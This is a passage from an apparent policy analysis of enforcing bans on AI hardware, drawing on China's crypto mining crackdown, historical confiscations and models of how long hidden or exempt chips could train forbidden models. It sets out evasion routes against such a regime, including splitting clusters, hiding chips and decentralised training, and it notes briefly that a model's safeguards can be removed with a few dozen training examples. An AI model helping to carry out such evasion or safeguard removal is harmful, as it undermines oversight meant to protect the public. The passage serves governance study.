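China's campaign against cryptocurrency mining is the closest precedent in computing. Bitcoin miners run specialised machines that make vast numbers of guesses at the answer to a mathematical puzzle, and whoever finds an answer first earns new bitcoins. In May 2021 a committee of China's cabinet called for a crackdown. Over the next few weeks several provinces either ordered mining sites to close or cut off their power, and in September the central government extended the ban to the whole country. Because the ban was on mining, owners could still sell their machines or ship them abroad.

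The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, part of the University of Cambridge, has published estimates of China's share of the world's hash rate.

| Month | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75% |
| April 2021, just before the crackdown | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Owners of the Chinese machines switched them off, moved them abroad or ran them in secret. The shutdowns are the easiest to see. Cambridge found that the worldwide hash rate fell by 38% in June 2021, which means a large part of China's mining industry stopped almost at once.

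Changes in countries' shares of mining exaggerate how many machines moved abroad, because a country's share also rises when machines elsewhere are switched off. The American share rose from 17% in April to 35% in August, and Kazakhstan's from 8% to 18%. Without China's 46%, the American share would have been 17 ÷ 54, or 31%, and Kazakhstan's would have been 15%, even if no machines had moved. Some machines did move, but by August they accounted for only a small part of the change. Relocation continued as owners found space and electricity abroad, and by the end of 2021 the worldwide hash rate had returned to its earlier peak.

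Covert mining is the hardest to measure because Cambridge's method depends on internet addresses. Most miners join pools, which combine the work of many machines and share the rewards. A pool can see the address each machine connects from. Several pools gave Cambridge summaries of the locations indicated by these addresses, and the researchers assumed that the rest of the network was similar.

A miner in Sichuan who connected through a server in Germany appeared to be in Germany. Cambridge suspected that this had inflated the German and Irish shares. It also doubted that China's share had really risen from 0% to 22% within a month. Many miners had probably continued in secret all along, at first using foreign servers to hide their location and later becoming less careful.

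The estimate could also be wrong in the other direction. The cooperating pools covered only about a third of the network, and most were of Chinese origin, so they may have had more Chinese customers than other pools.

If the 21% figure is about right and the network had returned to roughly its old size, Chinese miners were still doing about half as much mining in January 2022 as before the crackdown. Later evidence suggests a recovery. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China had about 14% of the world's hash rate, according to the data service Hashrate Index. It also reported that Canaan, a maker of mining machines, earned 30% of its 2024 revenue in China, up from 3% in 2022, and sales are harder to disguise than internet addresses.

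China was probably doing more mining than before the ban, although on newer and more efficient machines. Its share of the worldwide hash rate had fallen from 46% to 14%, but the worldwide total had grown at least sixfold.

China's government destroyed the open industry of giant cryptocurrency mining farms. The farms needed large amounts of power from a grid that state companies controlled, and Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting them. Miners who stayed reportedly split their machines among small sites, some next to small hydroelectric dams that could supply power without the grid.

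Some also had help from officials. In 2023 a Chinese court sentenced Xiao Yi, a former party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, to life in prison for bribery and abuse of power. Before the national ban, he had supported a company whose 160,000 mining machines used about a tenth of the city's electricity. He also had subordinates falsify statistics to conceal it, so power records are good evidence only if the people who keep them are honest.

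Inspectors enforcing an AI ban would get less help from internet traffic than with the mining ban, because miners have to stay in contact with a pool to get paid, but a developer can train a model without any outside connection. The inspectors would, however, be looking for larger targets. Large training runs need many chips with fast links between them, whereas miners can split a farm into a thousand independent machines and lose almost nothing.

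### What decided the outcomes

The table compares these cases with AI hardware. A large cluster here means at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, and a small one means 16, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

| | Easy to hide? | Does use give it away? | Outside supplies | Existing records | Possible informers | Can it leave the country? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold coins, US | Yes | Only when spent | None | Recent bank withdrawals | Bank staff | Yes, by smuggling |
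| Radios, Netherlands | Yes | Only by sound | Electricity, spare valves | Post office and shop records | Neighbours | Little reason to |
| Radios, Soviet Union | Yes | Only by sound | Electricity, spare valves | Owners' registrations | Neighbours, a large police network | No |
| Typewriters, Romania | Fairly | Yes, once pages circulate | Ribbons, paper | Type samples | Neighbours, a large police network | Hardly |
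| Mining machines, China | One machine, but not a farm | Yes, for a farm: power, heat and noise | Cheap power, internet | Power accounts | Staff, hotline callers | Yes, and many did |
| Data-centre chips in a large cluster | No | Yes: power and heat | Power, cooling, spare parts | Sales and power records | Technicians, suppliers | Yes, until exports stop |
| Small cluster | Yes | Rarely | An ordinary business power supply | Incomplete sales records | One or two people | Yes, in a van |
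| Single gaming card | Yes | No | A household socket | A few shop records | Family | Yes, in a suitcase |

Size matters because several of the other conditions depend on it. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws 14 megawatts of power, which turns into heat that large fans or cooling towers must remove from the building. Inspectors can look for the power line or photograph the site with a thermal camera.

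Sixteen H100s need about 22 kilowatts and use about 540 kilowatt-hours a day. That would stand out in a house, since an average American home uses about 30 kilowatt-hours a day, but not in a workshop or a small office building. A powerful gaming card running around the clock uses about 11 kilowatt-hours a day, and somebody who plays games all weekend produces much the same pattern for two days. Neither electricity records nor thermal images show whether the card is rendering a game or training a model.

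Even where heat reveals a site, it doesn't show what the site is used for. In May 2021 British police raided an industrial unit near Birmingham because a drone had detected a lot of heat, which they suspected came from a cannabis farm. They found about 100 Bitcoin miners running on stolen electricity. Police looking for small AI clusters this way would find that most warm buildings contained something else.

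Large sites are also more likely to have an informer. Suppose each person who knows about a hidden cluster has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 staff, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. With two people it is 4%. A reward would raise both figures, but someone who keeps a card at home doesn't need to tell anyone about it.

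Registers made before the order help most, as with New Zealand's guns, but they need enough detail to identify each item. If a register showed only that a household owned one radio, officials could not tell whether the household had handed in a different one, so a register of graphics cards would need serial numbers.

### How far a repressive state could go

A government willing to search homes at random, pay informers and punish whole families could probably do better than any of these examples. It could ban possession outright, so police would not have to prove what a card was for. It could also stop imports, and nobody can build a modern GPU at home. North Korea comes close to this with radios. It sells sets fixed to official stations and inspects them for alterations, though some people still listen to smuggled ones.

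Such a state would not have to find every card if it made owners too frightened to trade or connect them, because a single card is poorly suited to training a large model. A ruler who wants to prevent domestic challengers from building large clusters could probably achieve this.

Punishments would have to be extreme because each hidden card is unlikely to be found. If the police discover one hidden card in a thousand each year, a fine would have to exceed $700,000 to outweigh the value of a $700 card. Few owners could pay that, so the penalty would have to be prison or worse. Courts in a democracy would be unlikely to allow such sentences for keeping a graphics card, or the searches needed to find more of the cards.

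Confiscation would also be expensive for the state. Engineers, film studios, hospitals and scientists use the same GPUs as gamers, and a rule covering every computer that can run an AI model would reach most of the world's 1.5 billion PCs. At $300 each, they are worth $450 billion, and the work people do on them is worth far more each year. A government could take only the powerful cards, but then it would have to keep lowering the performance limit as algorithms improved. Remote access to monitored computers would replace some of the lost capacity, but not for a factory that needs its machines to work offline.

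The usual way to limit such losses is to exempt important users. Roosevelt allowed people who used gold in their work to top up small stocks without a licence, and let the Treasury license larger purchases for some other purposes. EHRI's *Aanvragen om vrijstelling van de inleveringsplicht van radiotoestellen* lists a file of requests from 1943 in which Dutch citizens asked the occupiers for permission to keep their radios. A government that restricted chips would face similar requests from its army, intelligence services and largest companies.

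Users can divert exempt hardware. If a regime exempted 5% of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, favoured users would keep 2 million. Diverting 1% of those would supply two clusters of 10,000 each. The people with exemptions would also be the best able to keep inspectors away, as Xiao was in Fuzhou. A general or minister with a private cluster could threaten a ruler more seriously than any number of gamers could.

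States that refuse to join are a harder problem, because other countries' police cannot enforce a ban there. Chinese miners could move abroad because the United States, Kazakhstan and other countries let them in. A country outside an AI regime would have even more reason to accept displaced chips, because it would gain an advantage over the countries that gave theirs up. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If China kept its chips while every other country confiscated theirs, it would have enough for 200 clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

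Letting the machines leave the country could be risky even for a ruler with purely domestic aims, who might otherwise welcome it. Exiles could use them to train a model abroad, and people at home could run it without a large cluster. A finished model with 70 billion parameters fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail, so it could be carried into the country.

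## Calculating how long a regime stays porous

Even a harsh confiscation leaves some chips in hiding or in countries outside the regime. How long those chips matter depends on how quickly they break and how quickly controlled chips outnumber them. A short calculation can combine these two rates.

### The basic formula

The calculation needs three numbers:

- *S*, the existing stock when chips with controls first ship
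- *r*, the fraction of old chips that go out of use for good each year
- *g*, the yearly growth factor of all computing power in use, so that *g* = 2 means it doubles every year.

After *t* years, *S*(1 − *r*)^*t* of the old computing power is still running, and total computing power has grown to *S* × *g*^*t*. Dividing the old part by the total gives the uncontrolled share, ((1 − *r*) ÷ *g*)^*t*.

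The table assumes a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, the rough extrapolation for autumn 2026, and an *r* of 9%. That rate comes from Meta's Llama 3 run and probably overstates permanent losses. The table gives the share for three growth rates. A *g* of 3.3 is the older estimate of recent growth, and 2.6 is the newer one. A *g* of 1.3 represents a slump, which could result from an electricity shortage or the end of the investment boom.

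| Years after controlled chips ship | Old computing power still running | Share if *g* = 3.3 | Share if *g* = 2.6 | Share if *g* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 million (91%) | 28% | 35% | 70% |
| 2 | 33 million (83%) | 8% | 12% | 49% |
| 3 | 30 million (75%) | 2% | 4% | 34% |
| 5 | 25 million (62%) | 0.2% | 0.5% | 17% |

By the third year, the old chips are a minor part of the total at either of the faster rates, although three-quarters of their computing power is still running. In a slump, they make up a third of the total.

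When growth is fast, the retirement rate hardly affects the share. At *g* = 2.6, halving *r* from 9% to 4.5% raises the third-year share only from 4.3% to 5.0%. The retirement rate has a larger effect on the quantity left in the long run. After ten years, about 16 million of the 40 million would survive at 9%, and about 25 million at 4.5%.

If factories stopped making chips altogether, no new controlled chips would dilute the old stock, and the uncontrolled share would stay at 100% until the last chip broke. A regime that aims to halt AI development would probably slow chip production, because companies that may not train large models have less reason to buy chips. Dilution would therefore help the strictest regimes least.

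### Delays, retrofits and hidden chips

The formula measures time from when controlled chips ship, which may be long after a law passes. Until then, *S* grows by a factor of *g* every year. A two-year delay multiplies it by about 11 if *g* is 3.3, by 6.8 if *g* is 2.6 and by 1.7 if *g* is 1.3. Fast growth helps once the controls arrive, but it also means that *S* increases more during any delay. CNAS estimates that developing secure hardware would take 18 months to 4 years, so two years is near the short end.

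A regime can make up for some of the delay by recovering old chips. If it brings a fraction *f* of them under control by any method, from firmware updates to seizure, the uncontrolled stock falls to *S*(1 − *f*)(1 − *r*)^*t*. The next table compares four cases three years from today.

| Case | Uncontrolled if *g* = 2.6 | Uncontrolled if *g* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled chips ship today, no recovery | 30 million (4.3%) | 30 million (34%) |
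| They ship in two years, no recovery | 246 million (35%) | 62 million (70%) |
| They ship in two years, half recovered | 123 million (18%) | 31 million (35%) |
| They ship in two years, 90% recovered | 25 million (3.5%) | 6 million (7%) |

At the recent growth rate, a regime that starts two years late has to recover 88% of the old chips to match one that starts on time and recovers none. In a slump, it has to recover about half.

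A recovery rate of 90% is conceivable only for data-centre chips. Five US companies hold about 71% of the world's AI computing power, so to reach 90% a regime would need all of their chips and two-thirds of everyone else's. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of an add-on security processor in under two years. On an optimistic view, it might then be ready when the first controlled chips ship.

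Hidden chips need a separate calculation, because no recovery programme reaches them and they disappear only by breaking. If owners hide *H* chips and a share *r* of them breaks each year, the time until *C* are left is ln(*H* ÷ *C*) ÷ −ln(1 − *r*). If owners hid 3% of the stock, about the same share as the median estimate for smuggling into China, that would be 1.2 million H100-equivalents. With 9% breaking each year, it would take 51 years for the number to fall to 10,000, which is enough for one large cluster.

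The figure of 51 years is an unreliable forecast because old electronics wear out faster than new ones. But even if 20% of the remaining chips broke each year, the wait would be more than 21 years. The danger could end sooner if the chips had many separate owners and were never brought together. A regime that can't tolerate one hidden cluster of 10,000 chips still has to find them, because waiting for them to break takes too long.

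### Guns, transformers and television receivers

Governments have exempted existing devices from new rules before, and two of those cases lasted long enough to compare with the formula.

In September 1994 the United States banned the manufacture, transfer and possession of certain semi-automatic guns, and of most ammunition magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The ban ran for ten years and exempted anything made before it took effect. Koper, Woods and Roth (2004), in *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, put the exempt stock at more than 1.5 million guns and, according to industry sources, about 25 million magazines. Importers brought in another 4.7 million magazines between 1995 and 2000, which was legal because they were made before the ban. These imports increased the country's stock of exempt magazines by nearly a fifth.

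The share of gun crimes involving the banned guns fell by 17% to 72% in the six cities that Koper and colleagues examined. However, criminals' use of other guns with large magazines stayed level or rose through at least the late 1990s in the four places with data. The researchers think the likely reason was the huge number of exempt magazines. They expected the ban's full effects to take several more years, but Congress let it expire in 2004.

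A magazine made in 1993 works about as well as one made in 2003, and the only new ones that civilians could buy held fewer rounds. In the formula, *r* was low and *g* was close to 1. AI chips are different as long as new ones keep getting much faster, because owners then have a reason to switch to a controlled chip.

PCBs are an example of a stock that nothing dilutes. Manufacturers used these toxic oils mainly as insulation in electrical equipment such as transformers, and made more than 1.3 million tonnes before production ended in 1993. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty in force since 2004, lets every member keep using equipment that already contains PCBs, but members are supposed to take it out of use by 2025 and manage the waste safely by 2028. They must make "determined efforts" to find, label and remove the equipment, starting with large containers of concentrated PCBs.

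*Persistent Problem* (Melymuk, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2022) reports that dilution and poor management had turned the original chemicals into about 17 million tonnes of contaminated material. By 2016, countries had eliminated only 17% of it, at about 200,000 tonnes a year. At that pace, the rest would take about 70 years. Meeting the 2028 deadline would have required eliminating about a million tonnes a year. By April 2025 both goals seemed out of reach, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), and the UN Environment Programme considered only 30% of countries to be on track.

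The average hides large differences between countries. Czechia and the Canadian province of Ontario reduced their stocks of pure PCBs by 99% in about ten years, while the United States, which has not joined the treaty, reduced its stock by about 3% between 2006 and 2020. European law gave Czechia a deadline of 2010 for its more contaminated equipment, and Canadian authorities keep databases of the sites that hold PCBs. American owners have to register PCB transformers but may choose whether to report their removal, so the US register is a poor guide to what is left. These differences in rules and record-keeping probably explain part of the gap. Transformers are large, fixed in place and usually owned by companies, so Czechia's success is more relevant to data-centre chips than to gaming cards.

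In November 2003, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered that digital television receivers made on or after 1 July 2005 must obey the "broadcast flag", a code in the signal that restricts redistribution of a programme. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005), the order exempted older receivers, so they could have gone on ignoring the code.

Groups representing libraries and consumers sued, and the court struck down the order less than two months before it was due to apply, so nobody found out how much the old receivers would have mattered. Davis Wright Tremaine's *D.C. Circuit Vacates FCC's Digital Television "Broadcast Flag" Regulations* (2005) reports that the FCC had exceeded its legal authority. *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, from EFF, a digital-rights group that helped lead the challenge, says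 the agency had no power over what a device does after it receives the signal.

Lawsuits therefore belong in any estimate of the delay. Manufacturers had about 20 months to sell unrestricted receivers before the order was due to take effect, and after the ruling they could keep selling them indefinitely. If a court struck down a chip rule and legislators needed two years to replace it, *S* would grow nearly sevenfold in that time at the recent rate.

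### Buying ahead of a rule

A warning can also increase *S* by encouraging people to buy early. American factories made 81% more AR-15-type rifles in 1993–94 than in 1990–91, while total rifle production rose by 22%. Prices of the rifles whose manufacture was about to be banned rose by nearly a third between 1993 and 1995, then returned to their earlier level in 1996. Koper and colleagues think the extra production had satisfied the demand. They caution that their price and production figures are mainly descriptive, but the pattern suggests that the debate in Congress helped keep exempt rifles cheap for years.

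Since the United States began restricting AI chip exports in October 2022, Chinese companies have several times bought chips ahead of expected new rules. Nvidia responded to the first rules with slightly weaker chips that it could still sell in China, such as the A800. According to press reports in August 2023, four of China's largest internet companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for that year, worth $1 billion, and another $4 billion of GPUs for 2024. They feared that the United States would tighten the rules, which it did that October. An A800 has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H100, so the 2023 order was equivalent to roughly 30,000 H100s.

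Companies did the same with memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. In 2024 Huawei, Baidu and others reportedly stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted its sale to China that December. A company with enough memory in storage can keep building AI chips after a rule takes effect. An estimate of *S* should therefore include parts that factories outside the regime could still assemble.

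A sudden rule gives buyers less time to stockpile. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion of H20s, another of Nvidia's weaker chips, in the first three months of 2025. When the US government began requiring licences in April, Nvidia had sold only $4.6 billion of them that quarter.

Chipmakers can't expand as quickly as gun makers, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Advance warning of controls might therefore add few chips to the world total and mostly change who owns them. The buyers who most want chips without controls would pay the most to get them before the deadline, which would be bad for a regulator even if the total barely grew. A government could address this by requiring registration of every chip sold from the day it announces its plans, even if the technical controls come later.

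### What the remaining chips could do

The largest training run whose size is publicly known is xAI's run for Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI. Developers rarely publish these figures, so later runs may well have been larger. Under the assumptions used earlier for H100s, about 160,000 of them would need three months to complete the Grok 4 run.

In the first table, 30 million H100-equivalents are left after three years, enough to do 190 such runs at once. Even the estimated 660,000 smuggled into China by the end of 2025 could complete one run in about three weeks, if someone could link them all.

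Leading developers, however, would keep increasing the computation they use. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After three more years at that rate, a leading training run would be 125 times larger and would occupy 20 million H100-equivalents for three months. The old chips could then support only one such run at a time, and only if their owners pooled about two-thirds of them. A rival with a few hundred thousand old chips would be far behind.

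Running a finished model takes much less hardware than training one. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 35 gigabytes if each parameter takes four bits, which fits in the memory of two good gaming cards. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, which fits in one server with eight H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would allow twice that many H100s without monitoring.

Anyone can already download many capable models. Gomes notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed versions on ordinary computers, where no cloud company can monitor them. He also cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that a model's safeguards can be removed in a few minutes with a few dozen training examples. Any realistic recovery programme would leave enough chips for people to run these models and remove their safeguards. Controls on old hardware can limit the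 training of new models, but they can't stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

A cluster of only 16 H100s running the 70-billion-parameter model could produce around 700 million words a day, assuming very roughly 10^14 useful operations a second for each chip. The same chips will probably be able to do more useful work over time. According to Epoch AI, the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task. Some of that drop comes from newer chips and price competition, but some comes from smaller models and better software that would work on old chips too.

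### Training across home computers

In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie wrote that training very powerful models (relative to the best models of the time) across many home computers is "unlikely to ever be feasible". This is one of their reasons for focusing on data centres. They were much less certain about training spread over several data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) similarly distinguishes large companies that link distant clusters from volunteers who pool machines over the internet.

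The main difficulty for volunteers is bandwidth. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, as an example. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, the ordinary method would take about 8 days to exchange the changes from a single training step, so the full run of 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

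Researchers have found several ways to send less data:

- Each machine can work alone for up to 500 steps before it exchanges anything.
- It can send only the largest changes, and round them to a few bits each.
- The machines can divide the model between them, so that each holds only a few layers and passes on compressed results.

These methods waste more computation as the number of participants grows. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. By extrapolation, 10,000 participants would need six times as much computation as a single data centre to get the same result.

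The table compares three models that developers trained over the internet with Grok 4.

| Model | Hardware | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 112 H100s at 14 sites | 6 × 10^22 | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Participants with at least eight B200s each | About 5 × 10^23 | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | About 60 outside machines at a time, mostly with gaming cards, and 44 of the developer's own | 3 × 10^22 | 1/16,000 |

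Anyone with the right hardware could join the training of Covenant-72B. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report that the model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre and released in 2023. It did slightly better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1% against 65.6%), and worse on some tests of common sense. But each participant used eight B200s rather than a home computer. These equal about 20 H100s, so each participant alone would have exceeded MIRI's proposed threshold for monitoring.

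Pluralis-8B is a better test of the claim about home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report that 330 outside machines took turns training the model over 40 days in May and June 2026. The machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s would have.

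That is an impressive result for such an unreliable collection of machines, but few of them can have been ordinary gaming PCs. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, while a gaming PC usually has 16 to 64. The median download speed across the machines was about 700 megabits a second, and more than a fifth of them had a data-centre card. Many were probably workstations or rented servers. Pluralis also kept the first and last parts of the model on its own hardware.

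The claim has therefore held up so far, although "ever" is hard to defend. Epoch AI thinks training at the frontier over the internet is technically feasible, and that the harder problem is collecting enough computers. It uses two earlier networks as a guide to how many people might join:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. That is similar to GPT-4, released in 2023.
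- The equipment of the Bitcoin network is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware would be enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, but Bitcoin pays its miners.

Training over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, four times as fast as training at the frontier. If both trends held, it would catch up in five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen before 2030. The two runs from 2026 somewhat support that doubt, since the larger one, Covenant-72B, falls within the range Epoch had already reported for 2025.

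A fixed limit is much easier to reach than a moving frontier. Training Covenant-72B took nearly half of the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft treaty sets as its limit. To reach the limit, Pluralis would need to do about 32 times as much computation as it did. If its network grew without losing efficiency, that would take about 3,400 machines for 40 days, or 370 machines for a year.

A network open to the public would at least be easy to notice. Pluralis showed its training progress on a public website, and a central service checked every machine before letting it join. The service received requests from 612 internet addresses. A government could have shut the service down or demanded the list of participants. Organisers who wanted secrecy would have to recruit people they trusted, which would make it harder to assemble thousands of machines.

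Linking several buildings full of old data-centre chips is a more realistic way around a ban. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. A government breaking a treaty would need only a small fraction of that power. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

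### Better algorithms

Retirement reduces the number of old chips, but better algorithms let each remaining chip achieve more. The MIRI reports cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. Suppose someone hides 10,000 H100s today and wants to train a model as capable as one that now takes 5 × 10^26 operations:

1. Today, the 10,000 chips would need about four years.
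2. After three years at a 9% loss rate, 7,536 chips are left.
3. Over the same three years, the computation required falls by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, to about 1.9 × 10^25 operations.
4. The remaining chips can do that in 71 days.

A quarter of the chips have broken, yet the cluster can do work that would take about 200,000 chips today. Two-thirds of the chips would have to break every year to offset the fall in the computation required. The exact estimate doesn't change the conclusion, because a cluster becomes more useful whenever the computation required falls faster than its chips fail. If 9% of the chips fail each year, a 10% yearly fall in the computation required is enough to make the cluster more useful.

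The gain for old chips is probably smaller than in this example. Some new methods save the most computation in very large runs, which a small cluster can't attempt. Others rely on features that old chips lack, such as fast arithmetic with four-bit numbers. A hidden team would also have to learn about the new methods, though developers publish many of them.

### Share or quantity

Aarne and Petrie accept that better algorithms will let smaller clusters reach any fixed level of ability, but they don't think this defeats a regime. The same algorithms help the owners of large clusters, who will still have the most capable models and can use them to defend against weaker ones. A model of a given ability therefore becomes less dangerous over time. On this view, a regime has to govern only the most advanced models of the day, and the uncontrolled share is the right thing to measure.

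The argument depends on defences keeping up with attacks. That is plausible for cyberattacks if someone installs the fixes, because a stronger model can find a flaw before a weaker one does. It is less convincing for an engineered virus, because even if a strong model designed a vaccine in a day, factories and clinics would still need months to make and deliver it. If a model of a certain ability is dangerous regardless of what models others have, the regime has to account for how much hardware could train it.

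The argument also assumes that the leaders keep advancing. Under a halt like the one MIRI proposes, nobody would be allowed to train the stronger models that are supposed to provide the defence. Few new chips would be sold, so the old ones would remain a large share of the total, and any progress in algorithms would make them more useful.

A ruler who wants to stay ahead of domestic challengers can mostly judge by share of computing power, but may also fear uses that don't require a leading model. An opposition group may need only a good enough model to translate banned books, write leaflets or find weak points in the state's computers, and could run it on a few old cards.

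Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet puts a lower limit on the size of model that regulation can affect, at least if enforcement relies on large data centres. Regulators could set their threshold above that limit and accept that smaller models will go unregulated, but they would then have to keep checking whether those models had become dangerous.

How long a regime stays porous depends heavily on the measure used. A government might be satisfied once old chips make up less than 5% of the world's computing power. With no further delay, that would take 2.9 years if computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, or 8.4 years if it grows 1.3-fold. But a regime trying to prevent a single forbidden training run would be worse off after three years than at the start. Of the 1.2 million hidden chips in the earlier example, about 900,000 would still work, and at the estimated rate of algorithmic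 progress they could train what would take 24 million chips today.
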